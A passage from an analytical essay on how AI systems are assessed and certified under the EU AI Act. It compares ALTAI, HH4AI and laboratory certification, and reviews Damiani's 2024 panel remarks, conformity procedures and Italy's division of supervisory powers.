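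The paper cites neither the guidelines nor ALTAI, the expert group's self-assessment checklist. This is odd, because the authors review tools from Microsoft, Google, IBM, OpenAI, Hugging Face and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and ALTAI is closer to their own method than most of these tools are. The overlap probably comes through the AI Act, which they do cite and which drew on the guidelines.

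Damiani knew of ALTAI. The 2023 certification paper cites it twice, along with the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, once as part of the push for certification and once as evidence of agreement that certification should cover everything involved in training and operating a model. This is a generous reading of ALTAI, which is a list that organisations use to assess themselves.

### What counts as proof

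The three approaches would require different evidence that the triage chatbot is fair. ALTAI requires only the hospital's own answers. HH4AI also requires the names of those responsible and documents showing that the controls work, but the hospital's staff judge the documents. Certification would require an accredited laboratory to run tests chosen by an outside authority. The laboratory might send the chatbot the same symptoms in fluent and in broken Italian, and compare the urgency of the resulting reports.

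The certificate is the strongest evidence of how the chatbot behaves, but it would do little to show whether a nurse has time to overrule the chatbot. HH4AI's questions about the organisation are more useful for that.

A questionnaire proves little if the organisation answering it also decides what its general questions mean. For example, a hospital could answer yes to "Do you have effective human oversight?" just because it has a written protocol, even if its staff don't use it.

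In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, Mantelero (2024), a legal scholar at the Polytechnic University of Turin, examines how the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights arose and sets out key elements for a model template. Mantelero (2025) criticises a primarily risk-based approach that doesn't put principles specific to AI at the centre of regulation. HH4AI is open to this objection. Its assessors ask how large an impact is and which controls would reduce it, and its examples of remedies are revised policies, extra controls, training and awareness programmes. A good assessment should also be able to conclude that the system should be abandoned, since for some uses that would be the right answer.

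Ceravolo and colleagues don't cite Mantelero, but they see some of the weaknesses of questionnaires. They criticise Microsoft's impact assessment because its reliance on qualitative judgements can limit consistency, but the same is true of their own three ratings. They also acknowledge that it remains unclear how to balance self-assessment with "empirical validation". They already require evidence for the controls, and they plan to add numerical measures of fairness, reliability and transparency and to engage more with stakeholders. Requiring evidence improves on a bare checklist, but the numerical measures will help only if someone other than the hospital can check how it produced them.

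*Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) offers one way to add such measures, using a framework that focuses on a model's outputs. Assessors identify the tasks through which the model might plausibly harm human rights in a given context, design metrics for each dimension of risk, including likelihood, and analyse the effects on rights across different uses. For the chatbot, one metric might be how often it understates the urgency of a heart attack, measured separately for men and women. In Phase 2, the hospital could submit the results, or a certificate from an outside laboratory, as evidence for its fairness controls. HH4AI already allows for such evidence but doesn't yet require it to come from a test.

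## Certification, conformity and who answers for an AI system

Damiani's joint papers present certification as a good way to show that an AI system deserves trust. Yet on a panel about the AI Act at the Ital-IA 2024 conference, Damiani, then president of CINI, doubted that anyone would truly certify AI. The source for his remark is CINI's *AI Act*, an unsigned paraphrase of the panel in Italian.

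### The 2024 panel

The chair, Daniele Nardi, director of CINI's AI laboratory, said there were no adequate tools for making scientifically valid checks that an AI system conforms to the rules. Damiani replied that there would be no true certification of AI. He argued that technology changes too fast for the norms, so the law would impose conformity instead. He gave the example of large language models, which had transformed what people use AI for and made the traditional criteria hard to apply. A certifier can write a test suite for a model that only scores loan applications, but a language model might both draft contracts and answer patients' questions, and testing the first use reveals little about the second.

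Damiani wanted the competent authorities to verify conformity rather than rely on companies' declarations alone. Responsibility would stay with the businesses that use AI models, whether they develop or buy them. He also wanted companies to build a culture of responsible use, with universities providing training and support.

Guido Scorza, then a board member of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, was more sceptical about certification. He called the certifications under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, complex and ineffective. Companies often can't wait for a certificate before launching a product, he said, and rules can be obsolete soon after they take effect. He also expected that large firms would cope but small ones would end up operating outside the law. Scorza thought it more sensible to rely on accountability, where organisations take responsibility for respecting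 the rules when they make decisions. That would avoid the wait for a certificate, but a regulator investigating a complaint would still need evidence of what the company had done.

Antonio Palumbo, of the Naples branch of the employers' federation Confindustria, said that companies often rely on their own values because the criteria for certification are broad and ambiguous. Many AI applications were already in use without a certificate. He is probably right about business practice, but a company's own values give customers little protection, because customers can't inspect them or tell a careful firm from one that only sounds careful.

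### Did Damiani change his mind?

Damiani co-signed the 2023 call for certification but may have changed his mind by the 2024 panel. The language models that prompted his doubts there are much harder to test than the single-task malware detector in the 2023 paper. But in 2026 he co-signed a certification scheme for applications built on such models, so if he had given up on certification in 2024, he must have returned to it within two years.

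Damiani may instead have been predicting what the law would do, without judging whether certification is scientifically possible. The panel was about the AI Act, and CINI reports the claim in the future tense, giving the obsolescence of norms as the reason. He could consistently believe that laboratories could certify AI systems and that legislators will settle for less. However, the difficulty with language models is partly technical, and Damiani also stressed the importance of conformity over certification, which sounds as if he preferred it as well as expected it.

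Another possible reading is that Damiani objected to certifying a model's training but not its behaviour. He said later in the panel that training is difficult to certify. This reading would fit his 2020 framework with Ardagna better than the 2023 scheme, because only the 2023 scheme requires access to the training. But the evidence for it is weak, because his main claim was about certifying AI in general and he made no exception for behaviour.

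The best reading seems to be that Damiani was making a forecast about law and also had a real doubt about language models. The 2026 paper starts from a similar doubt and redesigns certification in response. Since the panel, Damiani doesn't appear to have made any public statement of his own on compliance that would settle the question.

### Voluntary compliance and training data

Damiani told the panel that businesses should see the rules as a chance to improve their products. He saw great potential in voluntary initiatives to verify systems and their ethical compliance, and wanted universities and industry to develop products with ethics as a selling point. CINI's member universities could expect to do some of this work. That is acceptable as long as a university that helps a company prepare for an assessment doesn't also carry it out.

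His example of compliance that adds value was differential privacy, a way of analysing data that limits what the results can reveal about any one person. It works by adding random noise. Formally, a procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

A smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 0.1, adding a patient's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, since e^0.1 ≈ 1.105. A hospital with 412 diabetic patients might then publish 405 or 421, which is still accurate enough for planning. The commercial value presumably comes from using records that a hospital would otherwise have to keep to itself.

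Differential privacy doesn't fit well with Damiani's remark about training, because certifying the training may be easier in this case than certifying the behaviour. Developers can make a model differentially private by adding noise during training. Tests of the finished model can't confirm the privacy guarantee, so an assessor has to examine the training procedure.

Damiani also warned that low-quality sources of training data, in which he included web scraping and Wikipedia, could make a model's answers worse. Wikipedia is an odd example, because its sources and revision history are public, so it is easier to check than most of the web. Since training is hard to certify, Damiani suggested that businesses use data responsibly and document it. A company that buys a model instead of training its own can document only what the supplier discloses.

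### Models built and models bought

Damiani assigned responsibility to the businesses that use the models. Gabriele Mazzini, whom the panel's chair described as the "architect" of the AI Act, agreed with him about responsibility but placed it with the producer, which is not always the business using the model. Mazzini said the producer is responsible even if a notified body, an outside organisation authorised to assess conformity, assists.

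The two views coincide if a bank builds a credit-scoring system on a language model it bought. The bank is then the system's provider under the AI Act and must show that the whole system conforms. The views diverge if a hospital buys a finished triage chatbot. The vendor must show that the chatbot conforms, while the hospital has a deployer's duties, such as following the instructions, monitoring the chatbot and assigning competent people to oversee it. The hospital would take over the provider's duties if it put its own name on the chatbot or substantially modified it. Damiani's rule works well for the bank but needs a limit for the hospital, because a buyer can't answer for design choices it had no means of checking.

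An open letter to the Italian government, *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi*, had raised this problem on 26 November 2023, during the final negotiations on the Act. Its signatories wanted binding duties on the developers of large generative models. They argued that without such duties, small European companies would bear all the responsibility for compliance without controlling the models inside their products. They considered voluntary codes of conduct insufficient because nobody can impose penalties for breaking them.

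CINI's AI laboratory signed the letter as an institution, alongside scientific associations such as the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence. Damiani was president of CINI at the time, but he isn't among the hundreds of individual signatories, who include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Neither the laboratory's signature nor the absence of his own shows whether he agreed with the letter.

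Damiani's position at the panel is compatible with most of the letter, since he also wanted authorities to verify conformity. They differ most clearly on training data. The signatories considered the lack of transparency about this data a defect of the models and wanted regulation to address it, while Damiani appealed to the good sense of businesses. The letter's argument is stronger here, because even a conscientious buyer cannot document what a supplier does not disclose. The final Act is largely in line with the signatories' position. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give technical information to companies that build on their models and publish a summary of the content used for training.

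Garante Privacy's *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026) describes an Italian draft decree that would require a person with real and independent power to take the final decision on matters such as dismissing a worker. Workers could also ask for an intelligible explanation of the decision, including how far AI had influenced it. In *Audizione informale commissione Trasporti sull’atto del Governo n. 421* (2026), Teresa Numerico, a philosopher of technology at Roma Tre University, objected that people also need protection in other areas, such as access to credit, insurance premiums and welfare. A refused loan applicant would gain nothing from the draft and would have to rely on data protection law and the AI Act's right to an explanation.

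### When a provider may check its own system

Under the AI Act, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for recruitment, education and credit scoring, can assess conformity themselves. The provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that it designed and monitors the system as documented. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the system.

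This is more demanding than a checklist such as ALTAI, because the provider must keep its documentation and authorities can ask to see it. But nobody outside the company has to examine the evidence before the system goes on sale. At that point, customers are relying on the provider's own declaration that it complies, unless it has volunteered for an outside assessment.

The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as those for remote identification. Their providers may rely on internal checks only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise a notified body must assess the quality management system and the technical documentation. The body can examine the training data, and it must run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the provider's. This assessment is the closest the Act comes to the certification that Anisetti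 and colleagues proposed in 2023.

AI in a product that EU safety law already covers goes through the assessment procedure for that product. Software that helps doctors diagnose patients usually needs assessment by a notified body because medical device law requires it. Machinery is now an exception. Orlando and Zampone (2026) report in *Diritto e nuove tecnologie* that the Digital Omnibus moved it to a list of products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly, and that lawmakers must instead consider those requirements in future rules for the sector.

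Damiani's forecast therefore holds for most high-risk systems but not all, since notified bodies do issue certificates. Certificates for stand-alone systems can last up to four years, while developers may update their models every few months. The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, unless the provider specified the change in advance and the original assessment covered it. Mazzini told the panel that the US Food and Drug Administration had been exploring since 2017 how to keep products compliant as they evolve. Changing technology is therefore a stronger reason to change how systems are assessed than to stop certifying them.

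### Waiting for the standards

Harmonised standards turn general duties, such as "appropriate" accuracy, into specific technical requirements. If a provider follows one, its system is presumed to meet the part of the Act that the standard covers. The presumption starts only when the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal of the European Union.

CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies writing the standards, fell behind schedule, and the Commission gave the delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties. In October 2025 the two bodies announced measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. If standards are still missing when the duties begin in December 2027, biometric providers will need a notified body unless the Commission has issued specifications to fill the gap. A credit-scoring company will still be able to check itself, but will have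 to decide what "appropriate" means.

Accredia's *Norme tecniche e valutazione della conformità accreditata per lo sviluppo dei sistemi* (2024) argues for combining standards with assessment by accredited bodies. Accredia is Italy's national accreditation body, so the proposal would bring it more work. It tried two international documents on real applications. It used a technical report on bias in trials of systems that detect melanoma and sort patients with multiple sclerosis into groups. It also applied ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, to an anti-fraud project at Italy's public insurer for workplace accidents. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 may show that a company has sound procedures, but it doesn't establish that any particular model is fair.

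### Italy's supervisors

Damiani was cautious about the Italian bill under discussion in 2024, but trusted the agencies applying it to overcome its flaws. A decree that came into force on 23 October 2026 now sets out who these agencies are and what they can do. According to Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act*, it divides the work as follows:

| Authority | Role |
|---|---|
| AgID, the Agency for Digital Italy | Assesses and monitors the bodies that carry out conformity assessments |
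| ACN, the National Cybersecurity Agency | Supervises the market in general and is the contact point for the EU |
| Bank of Italy, CONSOB and IVASS | Supervise high-risk systems in banking, finance and insurance |
| Garante | Supervises sensitive areas such as biometrics and justice |

Under this arrangement the bank's lending model falls to the Bank of Italy, and most recruitment software to ACN.

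The main dispute is whether AgID and ACN are independent enough of the government. Scorza told the 2024 panel that there should be a clear line between promoting AI and protecting people from it, and that supervising the government is delicate when the government funds the supervisors. Paolo Atzeni, speaking for ACN, said the bill would make the agency responsible for inspections and penalties as well as for promoting AI in relation to cybersecurity. AgID's Massimiliano Pucciarelli expected the agencies and the Garante to continue working well together, but cooperation doesn't address Scorza's concern about funding.

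Numerico made a stronger objection to a parliamentary committee in July 2026. She argued that neither agency has the autonomy the AI Act requires, and that both would have to inspect public bodies and the executive that decides who runs the agencies. She wanted a single autonomous agency, partly because splitting powers between two would cause delays and give companies grounds to challenge penalties.

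In an opinion dated 14 July 2026, the Garante approved the draft on several conditions, none of which concerned the independence of AgID or ACN. This is weak evidence that the Garante was satisfied with their independence, since a 2025 law had already chosen the two agencies. Numerico's worry seems most serious for public uses outside the Garante's area, such as software that decides who receives welfare benefits. ACN has less obvious reason to be lenient with a private recruitment firm.

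When a biometric system intended for police use needs an outside assessment, the Garante is both the notified body and the supervisor, so it could later have to investigate a system it had approved. It asked the government to specify whether the state would be directly responsible for such assessments. Notified bodies normally need liability insurance, and without a clear rule it might be uncertain who would pay if the Garante approved a faulty system.

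A lack of money may limit oversight more than the division of powers does. The draft required the authorities to carry out their new tasks with existing resources, which Numerico thought guaranteed failure. The Garante said its funding was already insufficient. To verify conformity, as Damiani proposes, authorities need staff who can test a model, or at least recognise when a company's tests are inadequate.
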